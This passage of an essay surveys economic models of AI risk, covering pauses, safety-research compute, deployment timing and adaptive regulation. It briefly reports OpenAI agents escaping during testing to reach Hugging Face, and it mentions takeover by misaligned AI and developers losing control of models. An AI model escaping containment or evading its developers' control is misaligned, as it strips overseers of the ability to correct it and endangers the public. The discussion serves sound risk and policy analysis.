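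This works best when one safeguard covers many risky experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same whether one laboratory or ten are doing dangerous work. Safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy doesn't have this advantage, and neither do expert evaluations that each new AI model needs. Before the turning point, the threshold for ζ remains 1 in either case.

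### A world without a planner

Shulman objected that the planner in the first version of this argument "is assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner for the whole world would build no nuclear weapons for war, and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19 early. The discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner introduced his first draft, quotes the objection at length.

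Actual governments don't receive most of the benefit when they reduce a global risk. Even the largest country has only a small share of the world's people, and its politicians care about their own terms in office. Shulman argues, more fundamentally, that wealth may not help at all with risks that arise from conflict. A rich country can build dangerous weapons because it fears a rival, and getting richer doesn't remove the fear. Another participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* was less worried about too little safety spending than about competition between states changing the result entirely.

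One reply was that impatience is a bigger problem than national selfishness. If the United States valued foreigners' lives as much as its own citizens', it might be willing to pay about ten times as much for safety. Full concern for future generations could raise the amount by many orders of magnitude. But concern for the future can also make a race worse, because a government that cares about the next thousand years has more reason to want control over what happens in them.

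I find Shulman's objection convincing against the claim that wealth will bring adequate rules by itself.

This objection is weaker against the other half of the argument, since spending less time in a dangerous state lowers state risk whether or not anyone plans it. Wealth may also help without a planner. In a draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that competitors eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, though often later than would be best for everyone.

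Evidence also suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites growing consumption of health services and concludes that the data seem consistent with a shift from growth to safety. But this evidence applies only partly to catastrophe prevention, because patients get most of the benefit of their own health care, while the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes mostly to foreigners and people not yet born.

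### Whether restrictions can reach the danger

According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of one of Thorstad's papers, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a "time of perils", but objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treats consumption as the source of the risk. The most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, and consuming less doesn't necessarily reduce them.

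Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their current model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. Technology now raises the hazard directly, through A^α, but x still multiplies the whole hazard, so strict enough rules can suppress the danger from any technology. This assumption is reasonable for a factory or a commercial AI service, but less reasonable for knowledge that a small group could misuse at almost no cost, or for an AI model whose developer loses control of it during internal use. If part of the hazard doesn't respond to x, even the strictest rules can't reduce that part, and survival depends on something else reducing it.

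Forum reviewers of the 2019 draft also objected to the fixed exponents, because they saw no reason why the effects of consumption and safety spending on risk should stay constant as technology changes. Advanced AI might make safety measures much more effective, or society might move its consumption toward safer products. Either would make survival easier than the formula suggests, while a technology that is unusually hard to control would make it harder. A commenter under Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought that the earlier model's conclusions came mainly from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly. The conclusions now depend in a similar way on the condition that β exceeds α. Shulman and Thornley's estimate supports this condition for the first, cheapest safety measures, but there is no comparable evidence for a world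 that already gives up most of its possible consumption for safety.

### Is AI policy a severe and lasting failure?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that actual policy may be far from optimal, but they argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching strict regulation sooner.

Current policy looks severely inadequate. Shulman and Thornley reach that conclusion with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without giving special weight to the distant future. In the forum version, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, they add that a policy based on this analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one based on strong concern for future generations. For AI, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that global safety work is insufficient given the size and urgency of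 the risk.

Lax policy doesn't by itself make slower progress safer, however. Suppose it doubles the hazard at every technology level in the simulation, but rules still tighten as technology advances. The probability of survival falls from 65 percent to about 42 percent, and doubling the pace of progress brings it back to 65. Speed is more valuable in this case because each year spent at a dangerous level adds more risk. Slower progress is safer when rules lag behind technology, as with the legislature that takes 25 years to act however fast technology advances.

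AI policy could easily fail in that way. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that the model's benefits take centuries to appear, while people who worry about AI usually have the next 20 to 100 years in mind. In Aschenbrenner's graph, faster growth raised the risk over the first century. At 2 percent growth, people are only about 22 percent richer after a decade, which is unlikely to make them willing to pay much more for safety. If AI raised growth to 20 percent a year, they would become as rich in two and a half years as they otherwise would in 25, but legislatures, regulators and treaty negotiators would have only that long to respond.

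Even a failure that lasts only a few years may therefore matter, if those years contain most of the danger. Such a failure isn't inevitable. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which shows that officials can sometimes respond to capabilities within weeks, at least on questions of release.

Slower progress would give slow institutions more time to catch up, but this would help only if they used it. Another participant in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* discussion replied that risk depends on the resources people spend on safety, and that extra time does little to help a poor and reckless society.

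## When slower development gives safety research time to work

The case for speed assumes that protection advances together with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. They write the hazard rate as

δ = A · x

where A is again the technology level, but x now stands for policies and tools that make the world safer with each passing year, however fast technology moves. They set x = (1 + t)^(−2), where t is the number of years from now, so after ten years x has fallen to 1/121 of its starting value.

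Suppose technology grows slowly, as A = (1 + t)^0.5. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(−1.5), cumulative risk H is 2, and the survival probability is about 13.5 percent. If technology grows faster, as A = (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5). It still falls every year, but too slowly, so H is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

For any growth exponent n below 1, H is 1/(1 − n). A permanent halt (n = 0) gives H = 1 and a 37 percent chance of survival, which is higher than with any growth in this case. This reverses the earlier result about stagnation because the world keeps getting safer during the halt. Faster development increases the danger when it advances capabilities but not protection.

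Time alone makes hardly anything safer, but training researchers, running long experiments and passing laws all take time, which better technology shortens only partly. Amodei's argument for a slower pace relies on safety research in particular. Stronger AI may speed up that research too, so the counterexample can't settle the question for AI. Answering it requires a model of where safety knowledge comes from.

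### Safety knowledge as a product of research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a single AI developer during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A capability index, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period.

The developer divides its compute (specialised chips and the power to run them) among customers, capability research and safety research. At "full speed", customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Total compute doubles every six months and better models speed up capability research, so progress accelerates. Full-speed development takes 18 months, and the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

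Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S. The hazard rate per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

where h(F) is the state risk of having a model of capability F, k(F) is the transition risk per unit of capability gained, and Ḟ is the speed at which capability rises. The last factor is the protection from safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of risk, and what researchers learn from today's model keeps protecting people from later ones.

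Here the rate of transition risk is proportional to speed (ζ = 1), so speed alone does not change the total transition risk. A slower developer takes the same steps with more safety knowledge, which makes each step less dangerous, but it also spends more months exposed to state risk.

If safety research produces nothing, slower development only lengthens the exposure to risk. In Gan's calculation, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30, which in this case raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 80 percent.

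### The minimum learning time

Gan's regulator aims to keep the monthly hazard rate under a ceiling and to delay no capability level by more than 12 months compared with full-speed development. The 12-month limit represents the developer's lead, since a rival could overtake the developer during a longer delay. Both limits come from proposals by the AI Futures Project.

The ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge by the time the final model exists. Even if the developer has stopped advancing, that model's state risk must be no higher than the ceiling, c:

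h(1) · e^(−S) ≤ c, so S ≥ ln(h(1)/c)

If safety knowledge can grow by at most M per month, the whole takeoff period must last at least

T ≥ ln(h(1)/c) / M

In Gan's scenario, the hazard rate h(1) is 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. If it stayed at that level, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 94 percent. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so researchers have to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings.

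At the usual 5 percent share of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Giving safety research all the compute, 20 times as much, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, partly because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. At this maximum speed, halving the later hazard takes 2.9 months, so the learning takes at least 17.2 months.

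The developer can't shorten this time by pausing or reordering its work. It has 30 months, the 18 of full-speed development plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises. Even above 0.57 the developer may fail, because the calculation includes no compute for building the models.

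### Learning first and developing afterwards

Gan also constructs a policy, called learn-then-replay, that does keep both promises. For 12 months the developer puts all its compute into safety research and holds capability constant. The developer then follows the original development path exactly one year late.

By then its total compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original capability research with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The remaining 87.5 percent continues to go to safety research. Customers get nothing until the takeoff period ends in month 30.

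This policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at that threshold and 2 percent at the assumed productivity, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, nobody knows whether some other policy would succeed.

Under the policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. A regulator confident that safety research is at least as productive as assumed could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and some compute left for customers during development. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and an 8 percent risk would remain if productivity is exactly as assumed.

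Most of this safety comes from the learning rather than the ceiling itself. If the hazard rate stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The ceiling helps here because meeting it at the end requires so much safety knowledge that the risk is far below the ceiling for most of the period.

The policy also depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of that knowledge loses its value as models grow more capable, learn-then-replay requires a productivity of 1.07 and fails at the assumed productivity. Lengthening the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months makes the promises somewhat easier to keep, but raises the cost of the full policy to 43 percent of five-year service value.

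### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18-month takeoff period, the 75 percent risk and the year of available delay. It also judged that a system of outside risk assessments and government caps would lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan derives the 8.3 percent a month by treating that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculating how productive safety research must be for such a pause to lower the risk from 75 percent to 40. The scenario assumes that a year of safety research greatly reduces risk, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

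Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Rerunning the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent leaves the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, but this is because the reruns lower the ceiling in proportion to the risk.

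With the ceiling fixed at 0.0492 a month, the minimum learning time depends heavily on the starting estimate of full-speed risk. By the same formula, the minimum falls from 17.2 months to about 10.5 if that risk is 25 percent, and to about 6 if it is 10 percent. At 5 percent, full-speed development never breaches the ceiling, so the regulator doesn't need to delay anything. People who fully agree about how safety research works can therefore disagree about whether this ceiling should slow development at all.

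### What happens to the compute during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on pauses agreed between countries, explains that only state risk remains during a pause and that it falls as safety knowledge grows. How fast the risk falls depends on what the developer does with the compute it no longer uses for capability research.

The table gives the probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause in which the freed compute goes either to safety research or to customers. The last column is for a developer that doesn't pause but moves some compute from customers to safety research. Gan adjusts the hazards so that developing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every row, and starts each pause at its best date.

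| Productivity of safety research | Pause, freed compute to safety | Pause, freed compute to customers | No pause, more safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 20% | 63% | 46% |
| Half | 40% | 67% | 60% |
| A quarter | 54% | 69% | 68% |

At the assumed productivity, the pause lowers the risk by 54.8 percentage points if the compute goes to safety research, but by only 12.3 points if it goes to customers. Researchers learn about twice as fast as usual in the first case and at half the usual speed in the second, where they learn mostly by studying models already in use. The developer that never pauses does better than the one that pauses and gives the compute to customers, at least until productivity is very low.

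A rule that only stops capability research would therefore miss most of the possible benefit. Requiring developers to redirect the compute to safety research is harder to enforce, because outsiders can tell training from serving customers more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. If a fifth of the compute supposedly used for safety research advances capability anyway, the 54.8 points fall to 48.7.

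In this model, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later moves through the dangerous levels faster and accumulates less state risk there. This benefit depends on ζ being 1. If ζ is higher, the rush after the pause could increase risk, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause can backfire.

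More safety research need not slow development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, and the developer does much of the extra safety work early, a starting risk of 75 percent falls to 51 percent, and one of 25 percent falls to 14 percent, without delaying any capability level. With the same loss to customers, the best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

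Slowing capability research harms customers because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that is freed when the research finishes. In the baseline, it becomes the source of safety compute that is less harmful to customers if they will receive less than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period. It is also less harmful when capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute. That may well be the realistic case, because Gan notes that in one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers.

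### When another month is worth waiting for

Whether a month's delay lowers risk depends on how much the added safety knowledge reduces later risk, compared with the state risk of waiting. If the developer then resumes the same path, a short delay lowers cumulative risk when

m · R > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, R is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the present state risk per month.

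At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, R is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. A month's delay therefore lowers cumulative risk by about 0.117, which reduces the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. The gain shrinks as development proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous and little risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the freed compute goes to safety research, the gain stays positive until month 16.7.

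The physicist-style simplicity of an older model makes the same trade-off easier to see.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that the world faces a constant background risk of extinction until it deploys a superintelligent system, which either causes a catastrophe or ends the background risk. Waiting improves the odds of survival as long as the chance of a successful deployment grows each year by a larger percentage than the annual background risk.

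Suppose deployment risk falls by a fraction g a year and the background risk is r a year. The best time to deploy is when deployment risk has fallen to r/(r + g). With g at 10 percent and r at 0.1 percent, this threshold is about 1 percent. If deployment risk starts at 20 percent, it takes about 30 years to fall to the threshold.

A government that fears for its own survival would deploy sooner. If it puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year, then under the formula it would accept a deployment risk of about 9 percent. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques could therefore increase total risk, by making deployment attractive to such a government before it is wise for humanity. Total risk would increase only if the government would otherwise have waited for a lower deployment risk.

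Bostrom's basic model has the same structure but gives much shorter waits, because it counts ordinary deaths from disease and ageing as a harm of delay. It sets the background risk of death at 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months instead of 30 years. The two models' assumptions about safety research are almost the same here, so the gap comes mainly from how they count the harm of waiting.

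Bostrom's waiting times therefore do not show how to minimise the risk of extinction. In the forum version of the paper, he writes that he left that question for future work and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Early or late

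Bostrom's argument about when to pause is more relevant to safety than his figures for how long to wait. He expects moderate progress while researchers can study only weaker systems, then a "safety windfall" once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could test the actual system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He supposes that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slow down as the remaining problems became harder. He therefore favours moving quickly toward the capability and pausing briefly before full deployment.

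In Gan's scenario, by contrast, the best time for a year-long pause is the very beginning. Gan tests how far Bostrom's assumptions change this:

| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best start of pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
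| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Pausing later is clearly better only if safety research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, the gain is just 3 points. If research productivity more than tripled, the case for a later pause could be stronger, but nobody has shown how much it would rise.

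The two models also differ on how dangerous a finished but undeployed system is. In Bostrom's basic model, the danger comes when the system is launched, so researchers can study it beforehand without risking a catastrophe. In Gan's model, a system adds state risk as soon as the developer has it. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during testing, which suggests the risk before release isn't zero. But if containment works well, a late pause is much more attractive than Gan's scenario implies.

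A late pause is also harder to time. In the scenario, capability advances as much in the last three months as in the previous fifteen, so a decision made two months late could miss the useful period entirely. But an early pause carries a political risk that Gan leaves out. Bostrom points out that people may conclude the early pause was pointless and refuse another one when it would do more good.

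### What is known about the productivity of safety research

All these comparisons depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and Gan writes that nobody has measured this. Amodei thinks current models have made safety research much more productive. Even if he is right, higher productivity is not a measure of how much the research reduces the hazard.

Researchers can't directly measure how much a safety technique reduces the risk of catastrophe, because they can't count catastrophes with and without it. They can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they then have to judge what a lower rate means for the probability of catastrophe. They also need to know whether the technique still works on much stronger models. It is also unclear whether progress in safety research will speed up or slow down. More researchers and better AI tools should speed it up, but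 the remaining problems will get harder as the easiest ones are solved.

This uncertainty affects the choice between a ceiling on risk and a fixed-length pause. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the ceiling in Gan's simulations delays development by 52 months and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 95 percent, because the world spends so long at dangerous levels. A 12-month pause that gives the freed compute to safety research still lowers the risk by about 20 percentage points. The pause doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, but it limits the delay in advance and does less damage if safety research is less productive than hoped.

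## Learning about harms by waiting and by deploying

Safety research makes a technology less dangerous, but waiting can be worthwhile even if the danger stays the same, because people may learn how large it is before they commit to using the technology. Nobody knows whether wide use of advanced AI will end badly, so how strict deployment rules should be depends partly on what people can expect to learn about the danger and how they would learn it.

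Economists have long held that being able to delay a decision is valuable if the decision is hard to undo and more information will arrive later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies deciding when to adopt AI. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a permanent loss of 30 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20 percent. Adopting it now is worth 2 on average. If waiting a year shrinks the gain to 9 but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 7.2 on average, because people then adopt it only if it is safe.

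Waiting to learn about harms is useful only if someone learns something and can act on it. A pause that ends on a fixed date, regardless of what researchers find, leaves governments little to decide when it ends.

### When to start using a technology that may be harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build this idea into a model of a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. They have in mind mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy, or cyberattacks that disrupt production, so a disaster in their model is usually much less severe than a catastrophe.

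People initially assign probability μ to a disaster ever happening. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage each year, and with probability η it can't switch back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

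Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming:

dμ/dt = −λ · μ · (1 − μ)

With λ at 5 percent a year, a starting belief of 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and to 3 percent after 40.

Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and let the yearly damage after a disaster be d times N, where d is at least 1. If both technologies suit the sector equally well, it should switch once

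N − O > μ · λ · η · [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) · N/(ρ − g_N)]

ρ is again the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The left side is the extra output the sector gets this year. On the right, μ · λ · η is the chance per year of a disaster that traps the sector. The bracket adds up what a trapped sector loses, which is the old technology's output forever plus all the damage beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate gives the present value of a growing stream of future amounts.

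Their numerical example sets ρ at 4 percent, g_O at 2 percent, λ at 5 percent and η at one half. The two technologies start out equally good, and d ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors. The starting belief is 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the example also covers lesser misuses. These values are assumptions, not measurements of the danger from AI.

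In one example, a sector has d = 3 and its new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year. After 30 years without a disaster, the new technology produces about 20 percent more than the old one, but the expected loss equals 29 percent of the old output, so the sector should wait until about year 35 to switch.

The table applies the same formula to all sectors, for this growth rate and for a faster one.

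| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Share of sectors that should have switched, growth 2.6% | Same, growth 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and speed up later if sectors differ mainly in how much damage they would suffer. The expected loss is proportional to the believed probability of harm, so each time that probability halves, switching becomes worthwhile for sectors with roughly twice the net damage. If sectors differ mainly in how much they gain, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

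In this model, the technology causes damage only when it is used. If the disaster arrives before any sector has adopted the technology, people learn that it is harmful and lose nothing. The model therefore supports strict rules on use, but it can't show whether slower development would be safer, because it takes the pace of development as given.

### Why a faster technology may call for slower adoption

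In the example, the faster-growing technology takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with about 40 for the slower one. The sector with d = 3 should now wait about 48 years, until the new technology is 2.4 times as productive as the old.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth in a technology favors slower adoption. First, damage is proportional to what the technology can do, so losses grow faster in a sector that cannot stop using it. Second, rapid growth places most of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The term N/(ρ − g_N), where ρ is the discount rate and g_N is the growth rate, shows how strong these effects are. At a 4 percent discount rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year counts for 71 times its present yearly size, while one that grows by 3.8 percent counts for 500 times. As the growth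 rate approaches the discount rate, the optimal level of pre-disaster adoption falls to zero.

That also makes the example sensitive to the discount rate. If the rate is 6 percent and everything else is unchanged, the order reverses, with the faster technology reaching every sector after about 24 years and the slower one after about 31. The general result is only that faster growth reduces adoption after some date, and in this case every sector has switched by then. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can't cover an AI boom in which output grows by 20 percent a year.

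The result also fails in other cases. Early on, it can be better to adopt a faster-growing technology more widely because it overtakes the old one sooner, as in the table's first 20 years. If damage is smaller than the new technology's output, adoption should be higher when growth is faster, since the technology remains worth having even after a disaster. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also consider damage that does not depend on the technology's capability. Faster growth then speeds up adoption, and both technologies spread much sooner than in the main example.

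They argue that many dangers of AI grow with capability, since a better language model can produce better disinformation. That seems right for most misuse, but it is less clear for a danger such as unemployment, to which society may adjust as the technology improves.

### Taxes and bans by sector

Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. If a company bears damage of √d times output while society bears d times, the new technology reaches every sector after about 30 years instead of 40 at the lower growth rate, and after about 40 years instead of 60 at the higher one. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms.

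A tax on using the new technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. The right tax is the expected damage that the company would otherwise ignore:

tax = μ · λ · η · (d − c) · N/(ρ − g_N)

where c is the company's own damage as a multiple of output. For a sector with d = 4 and c = 2, after 20 years without a disaster, the tax would be 30 percent of output at the lower growth rate and more than twice the sector's output at the higher one. A tax that large is a ban in practice. It eventually falls to zero if people learn faster than the technology grows, meaning that λ is larger than g_N.

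A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider temporarily banning the most dangerous uses while leaving safer sectors free to adopt. They call this a regulatory sandbox, which is unrelated to a software sandbox. If companies ignore some of the damage, some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation, and adding a uniform tax can improve on it.

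The government needs some idea of which uses are most dangerous, though it doesn't need to know everything it would need to set perfect taxes. AI research itself could be one of the most dangerous uses.

### If only use reveals the harm

The economist Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that delay may teach people nothing. His model has two periods and a technology that may be harmful. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so people cannot discover the harm if no one uses the technology.

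In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, λ is the same whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so people learn just by waiting. Gans calls this "lab learning". The two papers differ on where knowledge comes from, but how much this changes the conclusion depends on whether people can undo adoption.

The next table applies Gans's model to one set of illustrative numbers. Full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, and the laboratory detects harm, if there is any, half the time. The last two columns give the best level of use in the first period.

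| How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 69% | 45% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

At a 27 percent chance of harm, using the technology produces an expected loss of 0.08 in the first period. It is still worth using if people can learn from its use and withdraw it afterwards, because the chance to continue with a technology known to be safe is worth about 0.66.

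If people can't undo adoption, learning from use makes an optimistic society more careful and a pessimistic one less careful. Both should try the technology on a limited scale. The laboratory row shows Acemoglu and Lensman's reason for delay. Even the optimistic society waits, because it can learn about the harm without exposing itself to it.

Which account fits AI depends on the harm. Laboratories can test whether a model helps a user write malicious software, but they can't easily find out what happens to students over ten years when every one of them has an AI tutor that also writes essays. Gans expects laboratory tests to be least reliable where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn and may also increase the risk, but they leave both possibilities to future work.

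Gans's case for faster adoption concerns harms such as job losses, misinformation and weak computer security. He associates catastrophic harm mostly with AGI and sets it aside, so citing his paper against restrictions on systems that could cause a catastrophe would go well beyond its subject.

### Limited release

If people can learn nearly as much from small-scale use of a technology as from full use, society has an option between waiting and releasing it to everyone. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, favours running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than pausing.

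Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study limited release in more detail. Their regulator either allows a new system at once or requires its developer to test it on a limited group of users, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome even if developers are too optimistic and the regulator can't tell what they really believe. Taxes don't, because developers who expect little harm also expect to pay little tax on it, and basing the tax on their stated beliefs gives them a reason to misreport those beliefs.

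The probability that a test produces information is (n/k)^a, where n is the number of test users, k is the number needed for certainty, and a is below 1. A test on 1 percent of the necessary users succeeds 10 percent of the time if a is 0.5, but 63 percent of the time if a is 0.1. No evidence establishes the value of a for AI, and it probably varies greatly. A hundred security experts may find most of the ways to misuse a hacking tool, but no small group can reproduce the effects of an entire country relying on AI.

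Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which the company gave its model Claude Mythos to selected users in April 2026 before any wider release. Such a release limits harm from ordinary use, and the developer can end it if something goes wrong, which is not possible in the same way once strangers have downloaded a copy of the model. But a limited release starts only after the developer has built the system, so nobody can learn from it in time about dangers that arise during training or internal use.

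### Speed limits that change with the evidence

People usually learn about a technology's harms both by waiting and by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a company chooses the level of a technology, which it can never lower later. The technology is either good or bad for society, and raising the level or letting time pass may reveal which. Some information may require both, for example when a side effect of a higher level becomes visible only after several years.

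The company doesn't choose as society would. It may ignore some of the harm, or gain more than its share if the technology succeeds. The company may also know things the regulator doesn't, including how much risk it wants to take, which makes taxes hard to set.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses everything it has learned so far to set the highest level the company may reach. It sets this limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The company may choose any level up to that limit without paying anything. The limit can rise sooner after good news and stay where it is after bad news.

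Theorem 1 proves that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how it weighs gains against harms. In the worst case, the company knows no more than the regulator and always goes up to the limit, so society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops earlier, it has seen a reason for caution strong enough to convince even a company more willing to take risks than society is. Stopping early also preserves the option to stay at a low level if more bad news arrives.

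By Theorem 2, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both gives the guarantee in Theorem 1 and never leaves the regulator with a reason to replace it later. This matters for AI because companies may expect a government to abandon its rules as soon as they become inconvenient.

The theorems concern the worst case, so a regulator who knew a company's beliefs might do better with another rule. The proofs also assume that the regulator can observe the level and enforce the limit, and they don't establish how high the limit should be or who should set it. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) similarly finds that, in environmental decisions, limits on early actions can make society better off if officials hold biased beliefs and nobody knows where a tipping point lies.

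Koh and Sanguanmoo define the level as the extent to which a company develops or deploys the technology, so their theorem covers both a cap on the capability of new models and a cap on the number of people who may use an existing one. It gives no reason to prefer either cap, so the paper isn't specifically an argument for slowing AI development. Because the model has only one level, it also can't show what happens when a limit on deployment leads a company to put more effort into development.

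Koh and Sanguanmoo add that their results still hold if the technology becomes better understood and also safer over time, for example because safety research progresses.

### Two reasons for stricter rules on a faster technology

In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, faster technological progress can call for stricter rules on use, but for largely different reasons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner knows the hazard and restricts technology because richer people gain less from further consumption. Acemoglu and Lensman exclude this effect of wealth by assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same however rich people are. Their planner is strict because the danger is uncertain and some mistakes are permanent.

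The two arguments lead to opposite policies over time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the rules keep tightening as technology advances, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's example they relax as years pass without a disaster, and every sector uses the new technology by year 60. A government persuaded by the wealth argument would build institutions that can keep tightening the rules for centuries. A government that is mainly waiting for information would write rules with a review date and loosen them if the evidence is good.

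AI probably calls for relaxing some rules with experience and keeping others. Experience may show that many current uses are harmless, and regulators can then drop the rules on those uses. For a danger that people already understand, such as a model that gives detailed help with making a biological weapon, more years without an incident are a poor reason to relax the rules.

### Small harms and a catastrophe that happens once

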